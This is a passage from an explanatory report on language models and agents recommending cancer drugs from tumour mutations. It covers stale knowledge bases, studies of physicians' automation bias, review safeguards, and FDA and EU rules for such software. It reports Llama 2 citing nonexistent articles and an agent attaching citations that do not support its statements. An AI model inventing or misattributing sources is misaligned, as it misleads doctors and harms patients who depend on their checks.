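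Live access to a database doesn't guarantee current advice. CIViC's entries record what studies found, and a study showing that tazemetostat shrinks tumours remains correct after the drug leaves the market. Separately checking every recommended drug against a current list of approvals would have caught the belantamab mafodotin and melflufen errors. That list would need updating too, since the FDA approved belantamab mafodotin again in October 2025 as part of a combination.

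### Conflicting, misapplied and faulty entries

If a system searches only one knowledge base, its user won't see when another disagrees. In 2020, for example, OncoKB and CKB reached opposite conclusions about neratinib for one HER2 variant. A system connected to only one of them would have given a confident answer with a real citation. A system that showed both entries with their dates would leave the decision to the doctor, but none of the tests above measured whether models do this reliably.

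Disagreement within one database is easier to handle. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to answer that the evidence in CIViC went against a conclusion or was contradictory. GPT-5 never gave either answer without the CIViC server.

A correct database entry can still lead to the wrong drug for a patient. One patient in Tübingen had a cancer where the stomach meets the oesophagus, with extra copies of the HER2 gene. The board chose trastuzumab deruxtecan, partly because the patient had already received trastuzumab, but the model had no information about earlier treatment. In the myeloma test, three systems suggested a cell therapy called ide-cel for patients who had received one earlier treatment, although its approval required at least two. Models can also misuse an entry they are given, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the Stanford tests.

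Mistakes in the database carry over into the answer. If the error rate that Reisle's group found in CIViC applied to the entries a doctor asks about, a program that copied CIViC perfectly would repeat an error in about one answer in 13. A benchmark that uses CIViC as its answer key would mark those answers as correct.

### Citations, versions and what they catch

A citation lets a doctor check a claim, but its reliability depends on whether software or the language model supplies it. The CIViC server returns the link and PubMed number with each entry, so the model only has to copy them. The Dresden agent numbers the retrieved passages and shows the original text. In Tübingen, Llama 2 wrote its own references, and 17% of them cited articles that don't exist, even though it had been given real ones.

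Llama 2 also cited real papers that had nothing to do with the question. To explain resistance to HER2 drugs, it cited a 1999 study of the structure of a different protein, RhoA. The Dresden agent's answers had about 13 citations each, and on average three of these didn't support the statement they were attached to, although the agent had compared its sentences with the sources before answering. Four citations in the whole test contradicted the statement.

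These results show how often citations are wrong, but not how many treatment errors a doctor would catch by reading them. Ferber and colleagues counted harmful statements and bad citations separately, so it is unclear from their totals whether the six harmful statements came with sources that would have exposed them. A doctor also can't learn from a citation about something the search missed, such as a newer approval or a second mutation that causes resistance.

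Recording the version of each source lets a hospital find out later why an answer was wrong. When OncoKB upgraded KRAS G12C in colorectal cancer in 2024, answers about it from earlier releases became out of date. If each report listed the release number, a hospital could find the affected patients and run their cases again. *Implementing generative artificial intelligence in precision oncology*, a 2026 review, calls for auditable logs, review by doctors, and trials at several hospitals. For the systems described here, there are no published tests of whether version records or update alerts prevent wrong prescriptions.

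## Whether doctors catch the errors

A doctor can reject the software's drug recommendation before the patient is treated, and the EU's AI Act requires this kind of human oversight for high-risk systems. The protection this gives patients depends on the share of errors that doctors catch. The earlier estimate of harm assumed that they catch 80%, but there seems to be no published measurement for drugs chosen from a tumour's mutations, so the evidence comes from other cancer decisions and other branches of medicine.

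### Why these errors are hard to catch

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026). Some trust in a program that is usually right is sensible, because a doctor who repeated all of its work would gain nothing from using it. The danger is that the doctor also trusts its occasional mistakes.

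Doctors often lack the knowledge needed to reject a variant-based recommendation. To reject the crizotinib that ChatGPT proposed for the Augsburg patient with rectal cancer, an oncologist would need to know that the drug's proven use is against ALK fusions, that the patient's ALK variant changes only a single amino acid, and that the POLE mutation had probably produced it by chance. An oncologist who mostly treats bowel cancer may never have prescribed an ALK drug.

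Doctors are also short of time, and Reisle's group found that checking a claim about a variant usually means reading the whole paper. If the software shows only a tier and a drug name, the doctor has to find the paper first.

According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to an algorithm more as its output gets harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps doctors with some tasks and not others. A radiologist can check a flagged spot on a mammogram by looking at it, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. This hypothesis is untested, but if it is right, a drug recommendation based on a rare variant is among the harder outputs to check.

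Even specialists sometimes disagree about what counts as an error, as the two oncologists who labelled lung cancer cases for Ashrafi and colleagues did.

### Doctors who believed a false label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians notice when an AI system has sorted patients wrongly. They asked physicians to imagine treating a rare, fictional disease with a drug still in development. An AI system had supposedly labelled each of 60 patients as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

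The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| Experiment | Measure | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" | Correct rating |
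|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works (105 physicians) | Patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| | Effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51 | 50 for both |
| Drug is useless (118 physicians) | Patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| | Effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

The physicians' treatment choices helped hide the mistake. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other. A physician who looked only at these overall rates would have thought the label was right. To see that it was wrong, they had to compare just the treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

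The false label also led the average physician to withhold the drug from about ten more patients in the "low sensitivity" group of 30 than in the other group. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so about five more patients in the "low sensitivity" group failed to recover.

In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this system made no measurable difference to how many patients they treated. The experiments can't show that AI itself was the cause, because no group saw labels from another source. The same team had found a similar pattern in members of the public without presenting the labels as AI-generated, so the effect may apply to any label, including one on a laboratory report.

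Oncologists can consult guidelines, the patient's history and colleagues, which these physicians could not. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label may be reasonable when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease. But learning from outcomes would be harder in a cancer clinic. The physicians in the experiment saw 60 results immediately, whereas an oncologist waits weeks for a scan and may see only two or three patients a year with a particular variant.

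### A prediction against a clinical trial

*Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, Lam and colleagues, 2024) is the experiment closest to choosing a cancer drug. It gave 32 physicians twelve versions of a case about a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma and asked them to choose between two unnamed treatments, "red" and "blue". The physicians first saw the results of a simulated randomised trial, in which patients on red always did better, then a machine-learning model's prediction for this patient, and then information about the model's quality. They chose a treatment after each step.

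In two versions, the patient met the trial's entry criteria and resembled the patients in the model's training data. When the model predicted no survival benefit from red, 21 physicians (66%) switched to blue. When it also predicted worse side effects with red, 28 (88%) switched. They did so before learning anything about how the researchers had trained or tested the model.

These switches were not necessarily mistakes. A trial reports an average result, and the patient in both versions had high-risk genetic changes, so a good model might have been right to contradict the trial. The researchers invented all the data, so there was no correct answer.

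In another version, the patient was too ill for the trial and also had kidney disease, which the model's training data covered poorly. The model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 physicians (72%) switched to blue. The researchers then told them that the training data had included no similar patients. Their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice. In an interview afterwards, one physician called this information "a disclaimer and not a big deal".

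For three versions of the case, the researchers also told the physicians whether the model could reproduce the trial's result in a separate group of patients. The physicians became more confident when it could and less confident when it couldn't, but 20 of the 32 were unable to describe this check correctly.

Half of these physicians were residents in internal medicine, 13 were training in haematology and oncology, and only three were fully trained specialists. Most oncologists on a tumour board have more experience, and a myeloma specialist would know the trials behind the real drugs. The physicians also couldn't ask for more information or decline to choose. The screen labelled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant than it was.

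### Faulty advice from AI systems

A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects physicians from a language model's mistakes (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. Half received the advice unmodified, and the other half received it with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

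Physicians offered the faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the whole gap came from those cases, the loss on them averaged about 28 points. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger.

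The training did not prevent the errors, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it can't show whether the training reduced them. The trial also tested diagnosis, which physicians practise daily. I expect errors about rare variants to be harder to catch, but nobody has run the same trial with them.

Experience gives doctors some protection against AI errors. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

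| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of these mammograms. But the test system's 30% error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings.

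What a system leaves out can also mislead doctors. In another study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain examined 60 cases with and without AI. On the cancers the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. Something similar could happen if software omits a suitable drug from its list, because a tumour board that starts from the list may stop looking for others.

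Before each session of radiotherapy for bladder cancer, software can redraw the outline of the area to irradiate, and a doctor corrects it. In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) picked places where two algorithms' outlines differed by more than 5 mm and asked 13 physicians to correct both, without telling them which algorithm had drawn which. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that was worse at the start was still worse after correction.

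The physicians usually changed the worse outline more, so they had noticed a problem, but on average about 70% of the original error remained. The best physician removed 57% of the error, and the weakest removed almost none. Physicians with more than two years' experience drawing outlines did moderately better.

This happened even though the physicians had the correct reference scan beside the new one and up to ten minutes per case. The physicians all came from one hospital, and the researchers had chosen the places where the algorithms disagreed most. The 70% figure doesn't carry over to tumour boards, because a drug choice, unlike an outline, often can't be partly right. But a board might similarly adjust a bad recommendation instead of discarding it, for example by lowering the dose of a drug that cannot work.

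### Evidence that AI helps doctors

The strongest evidence for AI comes from cancer screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists reading mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read each scan. AI also cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez notes that the rate of cancers appearing between screening rounds was no higher with AI, so it didn't seem to make the radiologists miss more. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

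The results for language models are more mixed. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have scored higher by submitting its answers. A later trial found a modest benefit from GPT-4 on patient-care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

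Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found a larger gain in dermatology. They tested 46 physicians with CORA, an assistant that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout. For each of 16 multiple-choice questions, the physicians gave an answer, saw CORA's answer and the texts behind it, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, but they did not do better than CORA alone.

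Doctors and AI together have sometimes done better than either alone. Vinas and colleagues cite several such studies, but note that most used AI systems with low error rates. That matters, because the benefit depends on how often the AI is right. In the dermatology study, physicians who were wrong accepted CORA's correct answer 64% of the time, and physicians who were right gave way to its wrong answer 35% of the time. If those rates stay the same, and doctors and AI make their mistakes independently:

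change in accuracy = (1 − d) × a × 0.64 − d × (1 − a) × 0.35

For doctors who are right 71% of the time without help, the AI helps if it is right more than about 57% of the time. For specialists who are right 90% of the time, the threshold is about 83%. Experienced specialists probably defer to it less often, which would lower their threshold. Still, the same program could improve a general oncologist's decisions and worsen an expert board's, and it could help with common variants but do harm with rare ones.

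*Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (Niraula, Cuneo and colleagues, 2025) reports that cancer specialists and residents used AI selectively. They chose radiotherapy doses for real past patients, first alone and then with an AI recommendation. They changed 41 of 72 decisions for lung cancer and 34 of 72 for liver cancer, mostly towards the AI's dose. Two of the nine people who assessed the lung cancer patients never changed a decision.

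The National Cancer Institute's *Will Experts Use Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Making Cancer Treatment Decisions?* reports that clinicians rejected AI suggestions that could be harmful. However, the clinicians themselves decided what was harmful, and the researchers had not planted any errors, so the study can't show how many bad suggestions the clinicians accepted. The clinicians also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's advice, which is good if the advice was right, but they could also have agreed more because they followed the same wrong advice.

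Language models can be much better than doctors at finding mistakes in documents. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) summarises a study by May and colleagues, who planted errors in invented cancer records, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or a laboratory value that didn't fit. In complex discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors, o4-mini found 87.8%, and oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run itself, found 35.6%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

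The specialists' 47.8% detection rate may be the closest estimate of the share of errors a cancer doctor catches when reading a finished document. If doctors caught errors at that rate when using software that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, about 52 patients would get the wrong treatment. But many of the planted errors contradicted something else in the record, and a model can find a contradiction without knowing whether a drug works against a variant. The summary also omits the false alarm rate, which matters because a program that flagged every line would find every error.

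### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on AI might also get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this. It covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI for other procedures. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% after (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

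The study was not randomised, so the patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. Sánchez treats the result as an early warning, not proof.

Nobody seems to have looked for the same effect in people who interpret tumour variants. It is plausible because junior oncologists and geneticists learn by preparing cases for the tumour board, and software would take over that work. A hospital might not notice the loss of skill until the software failed or handled a type of variant badly.

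People may also start making a program's mistakes themselves. In an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute (2026), *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had worked with a biased AI system kept making its errors after they stopped using it. They were not doctors, and their task was simply to judge the colour of cells. If doctors behave the same way, an oncologist who spent a year with software that overrates laboratory evidence might start to overrate that evidence too.

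### How to organise the review

A review could require doctors to write down their own choice before they see the software's. The Mainz tumour board did this, as did participants in the dermatology and radiotherapy-dose studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays also answered first, and their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 among students). None of these studies included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they don't show that the order helps. In the myeloma experiment, most physicians switched even though they had already chosen red.

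Deciding before seeing the software's recommendation gives the board a chance to think of a drug that the software missed, and leaves a record of who changed their mind. But the software then saves the board no preparation time, and saving that time is the main reason to buy it. A reasonable compromise would be to decide first only in cases with weak evidence, where both boards and software are least reliable.

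Showing sources is an uncertain safeguard. The physicians who used CORA had to rate whether each source supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and no source seemed to support it, 23 of the 25 physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer. When at least one source seemed to support it, only 8 of 23 did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not control which answers had convincing sources. They also hid the sources' titles, which might have alerted some readers. Even so, a source on the right topic can make a wrong answer more convincing. For a variant-based recommendation, the reviewer should confirm that the source covers the exact variant, cancer and drug. Chanda and colleagues recommend testing software that distinguishes sources that prove an answer from those that only cover the same subject.

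Warnings about an AI's errors help somewhat. Vicente and Matute told some university students that an AI system was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. The first group followed fewer of its wrong suggestions, although the information was identical. In a later experiment, people given the AI with a warning still made more errors than people without the AI.

Researchers tried a more specific warning in a 2026 trial with 72 physicians trained in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). The physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each case, which the researchers calculated from ratings by three other companies' models.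 This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the best-tested safeguard described here, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. Models can give the same wrong answer, as they often did on OncoKB levels in the Taiwanese test, and the traffic light could then be green. The safeguard would be more useful for errors that other models detect easily, such as a drug recommended for the wrong cancer.

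Another option is to have a second doctor check the AI's recommendation. If one doctor catches 48% of errors, two working independently would catch about 73%. The gain shrinks if the second doctor sees the first one's verdict, because people also follow wrong advice from colleagues. In one experiment that Sánchez cites, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert. There seems to be no trial of second readers for AI drug recommendations.

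Hospitals could also have a tumour board review every off-label suggestion, meaning a drug that regulators have not approved for that use. Nobody seems to have tested this rule either. It would catch vemurafenib alone for colorectal cancer, but not imatinib for a leukaemia patient with T315I, because imatinib is approved for that leukaemia. The rule should also cover any drug that a knowledge base lists as failing against one of the patient's variants, and any case in which a required test is missing. A conventional program can check all three conditions without a language model. The board's answer will still be uncertain when the evidence is weak, as the comparison of Japanese hospitals showed.

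Finally, hospitals can log what happens to each recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, proposes recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result, the final decision and any override of the AI. Sánchez suggests studying override rates as a safety indicator, but no one has yet validated them. Pooling such records could reveal patterns that individual doctors can't see. A sepsis alert used at hundreds of US hospitals missed two thirds of cases, which was discovered only when researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays.

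An override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If doctors override 3% of recommendations, the software may be right 97% of the time, or it may be wrong 10% of the time and the doctors may be missing most of the errors. A hospital could tell the difference by mixing fictional cases with known errors into the board's practice sessions, as the researchers did in the trials. If the board caught 16 of 20 planted errors, its true rate would probably be between 56% and 94%. That estimate is rough, but precise enough to identify a board that catches only a third of errors. Including some practice cases without AI advice would also show whether the board's own skill was declining.

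## Rules and professional guidance for clinical use

In the United States, a program that recommends cancer drugs may be exempt from regulation if a doctor can review the basis for its advice. European law treats nearly all such programs as medical devices, but the EU has postponed its strictest AI rules for them until August 2028. Until then, laboratories, hospitals and doctors are responsible for most of the checking.

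### The American test for decision support software

The FDA regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The developer usually needs the agency's permission to sell it and must report serious injuries. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
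2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

Developers decide whether their software qualifies, but the FDA can disagree. The agency explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January to replace a 2022 version and reissued on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance is not binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to pursue.

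Software that analyzes genomic data can fail the first criterion. A sequencing machine reads light signals from tagged DNA, and the FDA counts the resulting sequences as patterns. The agency also counts a variant call format (VCF) file, which lists a variant caller's results, as a pattern, even after the file is filtered for variants linked to disease. The table shows four of the agency's examples. The "no" answers apply only if the software also meets the fourth criterion.

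| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Takes an EGFR result that a doctor enters from an FDA-authorised lung cancer test, and lists the approved drugs that go with that test | No |
| Reads a VCF file and recommends approved treatments | Yes |
| Lists approved chemotherapy drugs for a cancer type, using the diagnosis and the pathologist's biopsy result | No |
| Reads the cancer's progression and the treatment history, then ranks treatments and suggests tests that match patients to drugs | No |

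The first two rows could involve the same mutation and the same drug. The distinction makes some sense, because a VCF file may contain sequencing errors that a laboratory would remove before issuing a report. But a program that mistakes one EGFR variant for another makes the same error whether the variant came from a VCF file or a laboratory report.

A full genomic report falls between the two rows. The FDA generally accepts a test result as medical information if the software uses it in line with the test's FDA-required labelling. Many hospital panels have no such labelling, and a page listing a patient's cancer-related variants closely resembles the filtered datasets the agency calls patterns. A cautious developer would assume software interpreting the whole page is a device.

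### When the software names one drug

Under the third criterion, the FDA accepts software that gives a ranked or unranked list of options, but not software that gives a specific treatment directive. Since January 2026, however, the agency has chosen not to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a single option, if only that option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

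Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left "clinically appropriate" undefined. For untreated lung cancer with EGFR L858R, osimertinib is one of several accepted choices, so a program that names only osimertinib probably doesn't qualify. It is harder to determine in advance whether a language model qualifies, because it may recommend three drugs for one patient and a single wrong one for the next.

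The FDA also limits the policy where genomic data are involved. In one of its examples, a program predicts heart disease from ordinary clinical facts. If the developer adds genetic variants with no established relevance to the prediction, the FDA treats the program as a device. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026) explain in their presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the added data make the program fail the first two criteria.

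### What the doctor must be able to review

The fourth criterion depends most on the doctor. The FDA recommends that the developer state the intended users and patients, the data the software needs, how it reaches its recommendations, and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should also show which data are missing or unexpected for this patient. Software for urgent decisions fails the criterion because the doctor has no time to check the recommendation.

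Two of the agency's examples show how much detail it expects. A program that uses a database of studies to rank approved chemotherapy drugs can stay outside the device rules because it gives the doctor the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, the reasons for the ranking and the warnings on the drugs' labels. A similar program for depression is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient.

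A language model with retrieval could provide the studies. It is less clear how it would show the reasons for its ranking, since models can give wrong explanations for right answers, as CGBench found.

The FDA also assumes that doctors have enough time and training to assess the evidence, and it warns about automation bias in the same guidance. It doesn't ask developers to show that doctors catch errors, although in some cases developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation. A general oncologist could have every document the FDA recommends and still miss an error about a rare ALK variant.

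According to Covington, opponents of the 2022 version of the FDA's policy, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the agency had added conditions that Congress never wrote and was holding back useful software. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the 2026 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a legal blog about the FDA, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) found it unusual that the agency made more than minor changes without asking for public comment. The law firm Cooley called the updates incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

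The exemption covers only software for health professionals. The FDA regards software that gives treatment recommendations to patients or carers as a device, though it may choose not to enforce the rules for low-risk products. The open-source programs that some patients use to rank therapies from their own genetic data therefore count as devices.

### Laboratory tests after the 2025 ruling

Many cancer gene panels are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate these tests as devices. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025, finding that the agency had exceeded its authority, and the FDA did not appeal (AABB, *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule*, 2025). In September 2025 the agency restored the old wording (FDA, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur*, 2025),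 removing ten words that had extended the definition of a diagnostic product to include products made by laboratories (Gonzalez, *Ten Words We Won't Miss*, 2025).

Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), a laboratory must establish the accuracy and repeatability of any test it developed before it reports patients' results from that test. CLIA inspectors do not judge whether a variant predicts that a drug will work. No federal agency has to approve the filter that separates tumour mutations from inherited or blood-cell variants before patients receive results.

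AABB, a professional body for transfusion and cell therapy, had joined other health organisations in opposing the FDA's rule, arguing that it could raise laboratories' costs, stifle innovation and compromise care. Such a rule involves a trade-off, because a small hospital laboratory might drop a useful test if it had to seek approval for every version.

The ruling concerned tests that laboratories develop. It doesn't exempt companies that sell interpretation software to laboratories, and the FDA's guidance still lists software that turns a file of gene variants (VCF) into drug advice as a device. The status of software that a laboratory writes for its own test is less clear.

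### The European Union

Two EU laws cover these products: the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR). The IVDR covers tests on samples such as blood and tissue, so software that mainly interprets data from these tests usually falls under it. Other treatment software falls under the MDR.

The EU has no general exemption for software whose advice a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Under the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation, most cancer and genetic tests are class C. For all these classes, an independent organisation authorised by a government, called a notified body, must examine the product or the manufacturer's quality system before sale. Hospital laboratories can make tests for their own patients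 without this examination if they meet conditions on quality and documentation.

The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include medical AI that a notified body must assess under the device law. The developer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage risks, test the system, keep records and design it for human oversight. The people overseeing the system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must monitor how it works.

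None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them for AI in medical devices and diagnostics from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties for the Act's other list of high-risk uses, such as some decisions about access to public services, now apply from 2 December 2027. The Act also covers providers outside the EU, including American companies, that place systems on the EU market (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

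Systems on the market before August 2028 are exempt from all the new duties until their design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to keep old models running. Replacing GPT-4o with a better model would probably count as a significant change, even if it reduced wrong recommendations. Adding newly approved drugs to the database might not, but the law doesn't specify this.

The timetable for assessors is also tight. Notified bodies that already assess medical devices can, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026. After that period ends in January 2028, about six months before the new duties begin, they need a designation under the AI Act itself. Notified bodies were already worried about their resources under other new device rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026).

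### The dispute over medical AI in Europe

AI medical devices came close to being exempted from the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform that would have kept these devices within the Act but lifted those requirements. The Commission could still have added specific rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026).

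Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the high-risk label without any meaningful obligations, and that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. Developers wanted the change, and *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from their trade association MedTech Europe, argued for a single route through device law. Gilbert, an expert interviewed by Medical Device Network, also favoured handling AI through device law but expected a "disorderly transition".

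On 7 May 2026 the Parliament and the member states agreed to keep medical devices and diagnostics under the full Act, while machinery makers got an exemption, as Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences* reports. As a concession to other industries, the Commission can limit duties that duplicate equally strict requirements in laws such as the MDR. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

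The rest of the Commission's device reform is still under negotiation. Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* (September 2026) that it would relax the classification of some devices and end fixed five-year recertification. Reclassified software that no longer needed a notified body would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act.

Great Britain regulates medical AI through its own device law. Since June 2025, manufacturers there have had to monitor their devices more closely and report serious incidents within 15 days instead of 30. In September 2025 the British regulator, the MHRA, set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

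### Three tools under these rules

In the United States, an effect predictor sold to help laboratories classify variants is a device, because it interprets patterns from sequencing. A laboratory that builds the predictor into its own test is probably subject only to CLIA and any state rules. In the EU, a company that sells the predictor needs a notified body to assess it. A hospital laboratory that builds its own version can use the in-house exemption, which would probably also keep the predictor out of the high-risk category.

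A chatbot that suggests drugs from a pasted genomic report is harder to classify because its legal status depends on what the company intends it for. A general chatbot that nobody markets for medical decisions is usually not a medical device, even if an oncologist uses it as one. The same chatbot is a medical device in the EU if a company sells it to tumour boards. In the United States, its status would then depend on the report and on how well the chatbot shows the reasons for its suggestions.

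A European hospital might instead adapt a general chatbot for its tumour board. Under the AI Act, anyone who gives a general system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider, with a provider's duties. The original company must then share technical documents, known failure modes and access for testing. Article 25 of the amended Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts a company that has clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can specify this in its terms of use, and from 2028 the hospital would then be responsible for a model it cannot inspect.

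An agent linked to patient records may combine several functions with different legal status. If it reads diagnoses and earlier treatments and ranks drugs, it resembles the software in the last row of the FDA's examples, which is not a device. If it also measures tumours on scans or predicts BRAF mutations from slides, as the Dresden agent did, those are device functions, which the FDA would assess separately. An agent that ordered the drug itself would go beyond supporting a recommendation. In the EU, the whole product would almost certainly need assessment by a notified body.

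The table shows who should check what. Some of these checks are legally required only if the tool counts as a medical device, but a careful hospital would do them anyway.

| Tool | Developer | Laboratory or hospital | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect predictor | Accuracy in each gene, and which variants it trained on | The whole process on its own samples, before the laboratory director signs the report | Whether the variant's effect is certain enough to act on |
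| Chatbot with a pasted report | Sources, known limits and missing data | Privacy, and results on past cases | That the evidence covers the exact variant, cancer and drug |
| Agent linked to records | Each tool it calls, and a log of each step | Which records it can read or change, and its results after every update | What it read, what it missed and every order |

### What professional bodies recommend

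The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) published guidance known as ELCAP in October 2025, describing it as the first structured recommendations for language models in cancer care. Twenty experts developed it between November 2024 and February 2025, using a literature review and the Delphi method, in which a panel votes in rounds until it reaches agreement (*ESMO guidance on the use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025)). ELCAP divides the tools into those for patients, those for clinicians, and systems that run in the background of an institution (*Harnessing Large Language Models in oncology*, ESMO Daily Reporter).

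ELCAP calls for chatbots used by patients to have supervision and a clear route to a human. Tools for clinicians need formal validation, openness about their limits and a human who remains accountable for the decision. Background systems need testing before use, continuous monitoring, and revalidation when the data sources or procedures change. Revalidation would have caught the change in GPT-4o that the Augsburg researchers noticed only because they repeated their cases a year later.

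ESMO's guidance covers assistants that work under human supervision. The society expects agents that act without a direct prompt to need separate guidance, so a hospital that connects one to its records has no equivalent advice from ESMO.

In 2024, the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) issued six broader principles covering transparency, informing patients and clinicians, fairness, accountability, institutional oversight and privacy, and keeping care centred on people. They set no limit on how many wrong recommendations a tumour board should accept.

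Laboratory standards include the 2017 AMP/ASCO/CAP guideline on grading and reporting tumour variants, and companion guidelines on validating sequencing panels and the software that processes them. Under these standards, a laboratory validates its whole process, including software versions and settings, on its own samples, and a qualified professional takes responsibility for the result.

### Local testing and monitoring after updates

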